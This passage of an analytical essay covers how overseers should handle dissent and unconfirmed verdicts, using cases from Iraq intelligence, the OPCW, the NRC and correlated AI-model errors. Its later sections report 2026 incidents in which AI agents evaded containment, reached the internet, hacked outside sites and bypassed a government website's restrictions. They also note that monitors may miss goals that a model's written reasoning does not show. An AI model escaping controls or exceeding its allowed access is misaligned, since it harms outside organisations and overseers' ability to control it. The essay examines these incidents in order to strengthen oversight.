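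The public learned less about the dissent. Senior officials first spoke about the tubes in September 2002 as if nobody disagreed, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), a research group that helped to expose the dispute. In October the CIA published a version of the estimate that mentioned only that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that other experts disagreed, but not that they included his own department's intelligence bureau. The White House released a fuller extract from the estimate in July 2003, four months after the invasion, according to the National Security Archive (2004).

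Policymakers therefore knew that experts disagreed, but they had no answer to the objection. White House officials later said they had relied on repeated assurances from George Tenet, the CIA director, according to *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence* (2004), a New York Times investigation. When the CIA told policymakers about the disagreement, it described the rocket explanation as a probable Iraqi "cover story". Once analysts treated contrary evidence as deception, hardly anything could have changed their minds.

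Some later papers also left out the State Department bureau's doubts about the reports of uranium from Africa, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. In October 2002 the bureau warned that the Niger documents might be fake. The CIA repeated the uranium claim to the military's most senior officer in January 2003 without mentioning that warning. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received the documents, it immediately found forged signatures, wrong titles and a date paired with the wrong day of the week.

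The American team that searched Iraq after the invasion concluded that the tubes were most likely meant for rockets. Some details puzzled the team, such as Iraq's acceptance of lower-quality, locally made tubes for the same rockets, but it attributed these largely to bureaucracy and fear of senior officials. The WMD Commission blamed poor analysis and found no sign that political pressure had changed the agencies' judgments. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, several analysts said they were under pressure not to speak publicly. Both accounts may be true, because analysts who are free to reach their own conclusions may still be kept from publishing them.

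### The Douma inspectors

On 7 April 2018 an attack in the Syrian town of Douma killed more than 40 people. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) reached the site two weeks later. Their final report, in March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Two gas cylinders lay in damaged buildings, and the obvious explanation was that an aircraft had dropped them.

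Two OPCW inspectors disagreed with how the organisation had handled the evidence. Ian Henderson, an engineer who had examined the cylinders in Douma, wrote that someone had probably placed them by hand. Brendan Whelan, a chemist, complained in June 2018 that managers had edited a draft to make the evidence for chlorine look stronger than it was. He argued that the traces of chlorine compounds were very small and that toxicologists had doubted whether chlorine explained the victims' symptoms. Both men said the organisation had shut out people who had worked in Douma, and both wanted a scientific hearing with the whole team. Others leaked their documents in 2019.

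The OPCW replied that Henderson had played only a minor supporting role and that Whelan had left before most of the analysis was done. It had also commissioned three outside engineering studies, which supported the finding that the cylinders had fallen from above. The director-general said the two men could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. He said Henderson's paper dealt with who was responsible, which was outside the team's mandate, and passed it to the OPCW's newly formed attribution team.

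In January 2023 the attribution team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. It also considered the claim that the attack was staged and found no solid evidence for it. These findings make the dissenters' account of the cylinders much less likely, but their complaint about procedure is stronger. The final report relied on outside engineers to explain how the cylinders had damaged the buildings, so the mandate was a poor reason to leave out an inspector's competing analysis. If the OPCW had printed his argument beside the outside studies and replied to each point, readers could have compared them in 2019 instead of learning about the disagreement from a leak.

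### A formal procedure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. Its staff can challenge a settled position by filing a "differing professional opinion". Under a directive from the NRC (2023), the process worked like this:

1. **Talk first.** The employee normally raises the disagreement with a manager. A separate process covers positions that are still in draft.
2. **File.** The employee describes the position, the objection, what could happen if the agency ignores it, and how urgent it is. A manager can file on behalf of someone who wants to stay unnamed.
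3. **Screen.** A programme manager decides within 10 working days whether to accept the case. Repeats of an old objection need significant new information.
4. **Review.** A panel of usually three people, normally including one from the employee's list of suggestions, has 75 working days to report. As far as possible, nobody on it should have helped to form the disputed position. The panel must ignore the employee's possible motives.
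5. **Answer.** A senior manager has 30 working days to send a written decision with reasons.
6. **Appeal.** The employee has 15 working days to appeal to the agency's executive director or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

The agency forbids reprisals, and its inspector general can investigate them. If staff send the commissioners a document that someone has formally disputed, they must attach the case file. But they need not mention the dispute in the document itself, so a busy commissioner could miss it.

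The panel is fairly independent, but the head of the office that took the disputed position usually makes the final decision and can reject the panel's advice. The appeal partly makes up for this.

A bigger weakness was how long an answer took. The agency aimed to finish a case within 135 working days, or about 27 weeks, and sometimes took longer. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a reactor where one of the two emergency generators exploded during a test. The NRC let the reactor keep running without it for up to 62 days, and staff filed formal objections. An answer that took 27 weeks could arrive about four months after such a permission had expired.

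In March 2026 the NRC cut its target for reviewing formal staff objections from 135 working days to between 11 and 21, depending on the issue's importance to safety. Reviewers now work on nothing else until they finish. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that two trials of the parallel process for drafts took an average of 7.5 working days. Two trials cannot show whether reviewers will still be thorough in a difficult case, especially while the agency is rewriting many of its safety rules. In September two senior members of Congress asked in a letter for every formal staff objection to the rule changes, along with management's responses (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

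### Can a second AI model dissent?

A second model is useful as a critic only if it is often right when the first is wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on the same multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

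A majority vote among models can discard correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, so on about 14 per cent of questions the majority answer was wrong and at least one other model was right. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but an office that keeps only the majority answer loses objections it could have checked.

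Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies on 568 questions, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. If their errors are equally large, averaging three forecasts with that correlation reduces error only as much as 1.2 independent forecasts would:

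3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.2

The typical figure among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, so three people's forecasts would be equivalent to about two independent ones. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other research and because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Choosing models from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often two models accept the same false claim. The answer depends on how often each model is wrong and how closely their errors match:

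both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 1 per cent. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. At those correlations, both models would accept 4.2 per cent of false claims if they came from the same family and 3.3 per cent if they came from different ones. Mixing families would remove some shared errors but still leave more than three times as many as if the errors were independent. In the actual tests, mixing families helped a little with that method and not at all with another.

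They also tried a check that needs no known answers, asking each model to judge a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the errors that pairs of models shared in their written answers. An office could easily do the same with "this was an explosion" and "this was not an explosion". The check would still miss a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

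### Models that argue opposite sides

In an AI debate, one model must defend a verdict and another must attack it, whatever answer each would have given alone. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models argued for different answers to questions about a story that the judge could not read. The models could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. For weaker AI models acting as judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent.

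The debaters had read a text that the judges had not, and the judges could trust the marked quotations. Google DeepMind researchers ran a wider set of tests with AI judges in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Debate helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but results were mixed when everyone had the same information. In both studies one of the two answers was correct, so one side was always defending the truth, but in a dispute over a real verdict both sides may be wrong.

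A model that must object will object to good verdicts as well as bad ones, so the fact that it objected is not evidence against a verdict, and only the content of the objection can help. A person can check a claim like "the station's clock was wrong that day," but "the evidence may be incomplete" applies to almost any verdict. An office should therefore use such a model to suggest checks, and keep a way for people who actually disagree to be heard.

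### What an objection should contain

In September 2002 the Energy Department's objection could have fitted on half a page:

- **Verdict in dispute:** the tubes are most likely for centrifuges.
- **Reason:** they have the same alloy and dimensions as the rocket tubes that Iraq declared in 1996.
- **Evidence that would help settle it:** the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq copied.
- **Answer due:** in ten working days, from rocket and centrifuge engineers who had no part in either agency's analysis.
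- **What should wait:** any irreversible step that depends on the tubes.

Every summary that repeats a verdict should name the body that objected and give its main reason. For an AI verdict, software can enforce this by displaying or forwarding the verdict only with the objection attached. If the answer to the objection changes the verdict, everyone who received the original should get the correction. This did not happen after the Kara Sea alert in 1997.

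The written answer should address the evidence, not just report how many agencies or models agreed. If no answer arrives on time, the verdict should carry the label "disputed", and irreversible steps should wait for a further fixed period. A senior overseer could still take those steps during that period but would have to sign a statement of reasons. The objection should not delay steps such as collecting data or asking the accused for an explanation, because these may resolve the disagreement.

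This might not have prevented the invasion of Iraq. The administration also made claims about chemical and biological weapons, and a president determined to act could have signed the statement anyway. But the CIA would have found it harder to refuse the rocket specifications if it had owed someone an answer about them.

### Delay and political motives

The most practical objection to such a procedure is that it would slow decisions down. If ten people review each decision and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of objecting, at least one will object to about 40 per cent of decisions (1 − 0.95^10). An office that stopped for every dissent would have little time for other work. The NRC handles thousands of decisions a year but only about ten formal disputes, which suggests that a demanding form and an informal discussion beforehand keep the number down. The low number may also mean that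 some staff are afraid to file.

AI could remove that natural limit, since a model can write hundreds of plausible objections in an hour. A sensible rule would require a named person to read and adopt an AI-written objection before anyone has to answer it. The NRC's rule against repeating old objections without new information would also help.

People can also dissent for political ends, or others can use their dissent that way. Russia cited the dissenting Douma inspectors to reject the finding against its ally, and some of the finding's defenders treated Russia's support as a reason to ignore the inspectors. Neither response is evidence of how the cylinders got there. The people who issue verdicts can also have political motives, as critics suspected of the 1980 White House panel on the satellite flash.

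The NRC's instruction to ignore motives is right when others can check the objection. Anyone with the tubes and the rocket drawings could have compared their dimensions, whatever they thought about the war. But motives matter when an objection depends on a secret source or on what one person claims to have seen. Reviewers then need access to the source or a second witness before they let the objection delay anything for long.

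## What should an overseer do between the verdict and the check?

In most cases the overseer should take a holding action, a limited and reversible step that reduces the harm of waiting, and decide at the start when it will end. Acting fully on an unconfirmed verdict makes sense only if waiting would be very harmful or the verdict is almost certainly true. If the verdict is probably false, or waiting would do little harm, the overseer should just collect more evidence.

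### Comparing the costs

Suppose a verdict has a probability p of being true, and a decisive check is on its way. Acting now does harm if the verdict is false. Call that harm F. Waiting does harm if the verdict is true, because the response comes late. Call that harm D. On average,

cost of acting now = (1 − p)F

cost of waiting = pD

Acting now is therefore cheaper only if

p > F / (F + D)

If F is 100 and D is 40, the threshold is 100/140, or about 71 per cent. For a verdict with an 80 per cent chance of being true, the expected loss is 20 from acting (0.2 × 100) and 32 from waiting (0.8 × 40), so acting is better.

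A holding action, such as freezing an account or pausing a machine, is often better than either acting fully on the verdict or waiting for the check. Suppose a holding action does 5 units of harm if the verdict is false and leaves 10 units of harm from the delay if it is true. If the verdict has an 80 per cent chance of being true, the average harm is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 10, or 9.

The best choice changes with p:

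| Chance the verdict is true | Act now | Wait | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 2 | 5.25 |
| 30% | 70 | 12 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 20 | 7.5 |
| 80% | 20 | 32 | 9 |
| 95% | 5 | 38 | 9.75 |

With these costs, holding is cheapest between about 14 and 90 per cent.

The loss from delay, D, matters just as much. If p stays at 80 per cent and holding always removes three quarters of that loss, then when D is 10 the expected loss is 20 from acting, 8 from waiting and 3 from holding. When D is 400, it is 20 from acting, 320 from waiting and 81 from holding. Acting has a lower expected loss than holding once D passes 95.

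For an event that is already over, D is often small. An underground test has finished by the time a seismometer records it, and waiting a week to protest does not make it worse. If a false accusation over the Kara Sea tremor would have done 20 times as much harm as a short delay, the threshold for making it was about 95 per cent. The American specialists thought only that the tremor might have been at the test site. D can be larger for an intruder inside a computer network, who may do more harm every minute.

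The percentages suggested earlier for each kind of action also imply a judgement about how the harm of acting wrongly compares with the harm of delay. Requiring 80 per cent for a public accusation treats a false accusation as four times as harmful as a delay, and requiring 95 per cent treats it as 19 times as harmful.

Overseers will get these calculations wrong if they count only their own losses. A government's false accusation does much of its damage to someone else, so the government may set F too low. A company that must pause its own work loses by pausing, while outsiders may suffer most of the harm if it continues, so the company may set D too low.

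### When the assumptions fail

Suppose the check is right only 90 per cent of the time, and never responding to a real violation would mean a loss of 150. If the violation is 80 per cent likely to be real, waiting for the check and then following it leads to an average loss of about 43, up from 32 with a perfect check. Holding first leads to an average loss of about 22, slightly more than the 20 from acting at once. Most of the increase comes from the 8 per cent of cases in which the violation is real but the check clears the suspect. An overseer should therefore find out how often a check misses real violations before relying on it.

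The check may also never come. The CTBTO found gas that it treats as confirmation after only two of North Korea's six tests. If the chance of a check arriving is one in three, and the overseer never responds without one, the average loss from waiting on a true verdict rises from 40 to about 113. The threshold for acting then falls from 71 to 47 per cent.

This may not justify acting on weaker evidence, because a false accusation does more harm when no check will ever reveal the mistake. If F rose to 250 for that reason, the threshold would return to 69 per cent. The overseer can avoid an endless wait by setting a date to decide with whatever evidence there is.

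A third problem is that p may be wrong. If a model gives 80 per cent when the true figure is 60, the expected loss is 40 from acting, 24 from waiting and 8 from holding. An overseer who trusted the model would choose acting over waiting, which is the worse of the two, but holding is still the best choice. The strongest argument for holding actions is that the overseer needs only a rough idea of p. Holding can still be the wrong choice if the error is very large. A flag for a rare event may have only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and the expected loss is then about 5 from holding and 0.4 from waiting.

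Finally, an opponent may exploit the delay. The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 during the test ban talks, then resumed on 1 September 1961 with a large series of tests prepared during the pause. A suspected state can also keep inspectors out while the radioactive xenon at a test site decays. A holding action should block the step that would benefit the opponent most during the delay, which is often destroying evidence.

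An opponent might instead provoke false verdicts on purpose. A hundred needless holding actions, each doing 5 units of damage, would do five times as much damage as one mistaken full response. An overseer who expects this should require some hard-to-fake evidence before each holding action.

### When to stop collecting evidence

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out when inspectors could stop testing a batch of supplies and accept or reject it. He published the method in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). After each new piece of evidence, the tester calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting all the evidence so far if the verdict is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the verdict is false. The tester continues until the ratio crosses one of two boundaries:

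upper boundary = (1 − β) / α

lower boundary = β / (1 − α)

Here α (alpha) is the acceptable chance of a false alarm, and β (beta) is the acceptable chance of a miss. With α at 1 per cent and β at 10 per cent, the boundaries are 90 and about 0.1. The tester accepts the verdict at or above the upper boundary, rejects it at or below the lower one, and otherwise collects more evidence.

Suppose each station has a 60 per cent chance of recording an explosion-like signal from an explosion and a 20 per cent chance of recording one from an earthquake. Each explosion-like signal then triples the likelihood ratio (0.6/0.2), and each earthquake-like signal halves it (0.4/0.8). If only the third of six stations records an earthquake-like signal, the ratio goes 3, 9, 4.5, 13.5, 40.5, 121.5, and the tester can stop. If the first four signals had been earthquake-like, the ratio would have fallen to about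 0.06, low enough to reject the verdict.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average than Wald's. The method also guards against testing until the desired answer turns up, because its boundaries allow for repeated looks. If an analyst instead applies an ordinary test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate after each of five equal batches of data, and stops at the first alarm, the real false alarm rate is about 14 per cent.

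The probability that the verdict is true depends on the base rate as well as the ratio. If one in 20 such events is an explosion, the ratio must reach 361 for a probability of 95 per cent, well above the upper boundary of 90. With the same base rate and the costs in the table above, a holding action becomes worthwhile at a ratio of about 3 and full action at about 180. A single explosion-like signal would therefore almost justify a hold.

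Multiplying the readings is valid only if their errors are independent. When American analysts overestimated Soviet yields, every station's reading contained the same error, so Wald's test would have reached the wrong boundary quickly. An office that asks one AI model the same question six times has a similar problem. The ratio can also stay between the boundaries for a long time, so the overseer still needs a deadline.

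### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has taken holding actions against its own models. In July 2026, several of them got around their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then decided run by run which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

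OpenAI based one of its precautions on an unconfirmed verdict. A model called Astra did well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out its own "Critical" rating for cyberattack ability, according to a news story reproduced by the office of US Rep. Ted Lieu. OpenAI required its strictest security for Astra without waiting for a final answer.

The new rules also put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue. If monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This implies pausing even when a real breach is very unlikely. If the teams pause whenever the chance of a real breach is at least 2 per cent, for example, they are treating an unchecked breach as 49 times as bad as a needless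 pause.

Both the monitoring and the pauses are burdensome. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers, and says the tighter security has caused great cost and delays to its research. Monitoring can also miss problems, because it examines a model's written reasoning where available, and that reasoning does not always reflect the model's goals accurately (Fortune, 2026). The absence of an alert is therefore only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

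On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web during a training run found a gap in the network filtering and used it to question a chatbot on the public internet. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. That is five times as long as the August rule gives people to dismiss an alarm.

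OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools. By then there was no doubt that one agent had reached the internet, but OpenAI stopped the others before it knew whether they could do the same. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes two conditions for resuming. The company had to validate that it had closed the gap and carry out more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

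Those conditions were specific enough for someone to check, although OpenAI itself decided when it had met them. OpenAI was vaguer in its other public statement, where it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026). It did not resume training the model that had reached the internet. It planned to replace that model with a fresh run (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026).

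OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and also if the system itself goes down. An outage will therefore sometimes stop harmless work, which is reasonable when a needless stop does little harm. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to stop the model, so a faster switch hardly helps if the people on duty take two hours to decide.

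On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards that automatically stop a training job, without waiting for a human decision, if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. An automatic stop failed in September, so OpenAI needs to keep testing this one.

### Triggers and a named decision-maker

An overseer should decide what will trigger a hold before there is a suspect. OpenAI had done part of this. Its safety case, a structured argument that a training run was safe, relied on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. When this proved false, the company had a reason to stop that did not depend on anyone's opinion of the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the incident, argues that companies should have to produce a safety case before continuing any advanced reinforcement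 learning run.

It is hard to hold anyone to a promise to pause unless they have said what would trigger the pause. In August Anthropic said that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Within weeks it had paused some training after its agents hacked outside organisations (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The two positions are consistent, but outsiders could have judged them better if Anthropic had said in August which failures would make it pause.

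In test monitoring, a trigger might be a shallow event that is within 50 kilometres of a known test site and has at least a 15 per cent chance of being an explosion. The hold might be to save all recordings, ask nearby stations for theirs and privately ask the state for an explanation.

One named person should have the authority to order the hold, with a deputy for when that person is asleep or unreachable. OpenAI's August rule gives the job to three teams, which makes it easier for each to assume that another is dealing with the alert. A team can also acknowledge an alert without deciding what to do about it.

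American politicians disagree about who should have the power to shut down a dangerous AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave that power with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. A company will usually know about a problem first and can act faster. A government official is more likely to give proper weight to harm outside the company, but has to rely on the company for most of the facts.

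A kill switch may not work, no matter who holds it. Stan cites experts who point out that large models run in data centres around the world, that engineers design these centres to survive the loss of any one part, and that the company may not control all of them. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models and, perhaps most usefully, to check regularly that it works.

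### Expiry, wording and correction

A hold should end on a fixed date unless someone renews it with written reasons. American federal courts do this with temporary restraining orders. A judge can issue one without hearing the other side, but it then expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension.

An end date matters because a hold costs more the longer it lasts. In the worked example, suppose the hold costs 5 a week if the verdict is false and the delay cost stays at 10 if the verdict is true. If the verdict is 80 per cent likely to be true, a one-week hold costs 9 on average. A twelve-week hold costs 20, as much as acting at once, and a 24-week hold costs as much as waiting. Whoever renews the hold should therefore recalculate p and the costs each time.

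With the original costs, the overseer should lift a hold once the chance of a violation falls below about 14 per cent. It should not require proof of innocence. In 1997 the CIA instead insisted on positive evidence of an earthquake.

A public statement should separate what the instruments recorded from what anyone has concluded. In August 1997 the US government described an event with "explosive characteristics" near the Russian test range. It could have said: "Seismic stations recorded a small event in the Novaya Zemlya region on 16 August. We do not yet know its cause or exact location. We have asked Russia for information and will report again by 1 September." Giving a date would also have committed officials to reporting again even if they had learned nothing new.

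The overseer needs a list of everyone who received the verdict to be able to send them all any correction. People the event may have harmed should hear about it early, even before anyone has confirmed what happened. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics in June 2026, but that the authorities learned of it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. If the agency that ran the site had heard in June, it could have begun its own check three months earlier.

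### Do holding actions harden into policy?

Temporary measures often last. In 1992 Congress suspended American nuclear tests for nine months, and successive presidents extended the pause for decades. In August OpenAI said its largest planned training run was on hold and gave no end date. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that by late October the company had announced that its most advanced models would no longer have any internet access during training.

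A measure can be justified even if it lasts a long time. The presidents who extended the testing moratorium did so openly, and OpenAI had learned from the September incident that its filtering could fail. A hold becomes a problem when it continues only because nobody has to defend it. This may happen because whoever lifts it would be blamed for a later disaster.

World trade law lets a country restrict imports provisionally when the scientific evidence about a health risk is insufficient, but the country must look for better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. In 1999 the World Trade Organization's appeals body upheld a ruling that Japan had failed to do so for its testing requirements on imported fruit and nuts. The case shows that such a duty can be enforced, but enforcement required another country with a reason to complain and a court to hear the complaint. When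 a company extends a hold on its own AI model, there may be neither a complainant nor a court.

### Do they signal guilt?

Outsiders may take a hold as proof that the overseer already believes the accusation. A freeze on a person's account or a sudden demand to a foreign government can do lasting damage, especially if the news leaks, even when the overseer soon withdraws it. The overseer should count this damage when choosing between holding and waiting. If damage to reputation raised the harm of a needless hold from 5 to 50 in the worked example, the overseer would need about a 63 per cent chance of a violation, rather than 14 per cent, to prefer holding.

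A standing rule can reduce the damage. If every event that meets the trigger leads to the same hold, people can infer little from it about what officials privately think. An office could also publish how its past holds ended. If it had lifted nine out of ten without finding a violation, people would have less reason to assume the worst about the next one. OpenAI said in September that it expected to "hit pause" again, which may make later pauses look more routine.

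The law offers two more remedies. Article 40 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council call for provisional measures in a dispute "without prejudice to the rights, claims, or position" of the parties. An overseer can use similar words when ordering a hold, though some newspapers will still treat the hold as a verdict. American courts normally require a party seeking a temporary restraining order to provide security, so that there is money to compensate the other side if the order was wrong. Compensating parties for mistaken holds would make overseers more careful about ordering holds and innocent parties less hostile to them.

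### Do rivals gain from the pause?

A company or country that pauses alone may fall behind one that does not. President Trump gave this reason in September 2026 for refusing to slow AI development, saying that the United States was "leading China by a lot" and would stay ahead. Condon reports that Trump had agreed with President Xi Jinping that week to share information about AI dangers.

The argument is much stronger against a long, general slowdown than against a short, specific hold. OpenAI's models were back in training 11 days after the September incident. A pause of that length can still matter in a close race, and a firm that expects to fall behind will be tempted to dismiss the next alarm as false.

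Rivals could remove part of that temptation by agreeing on common triggers. OpenAI has said it will press for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. But agreements between competitors carry legal risks. TechSpot reports that calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for a slowdown have helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit. A government could reduce that risk by setting the triggers itself, though it could bind only the companies under its jurisdiction.
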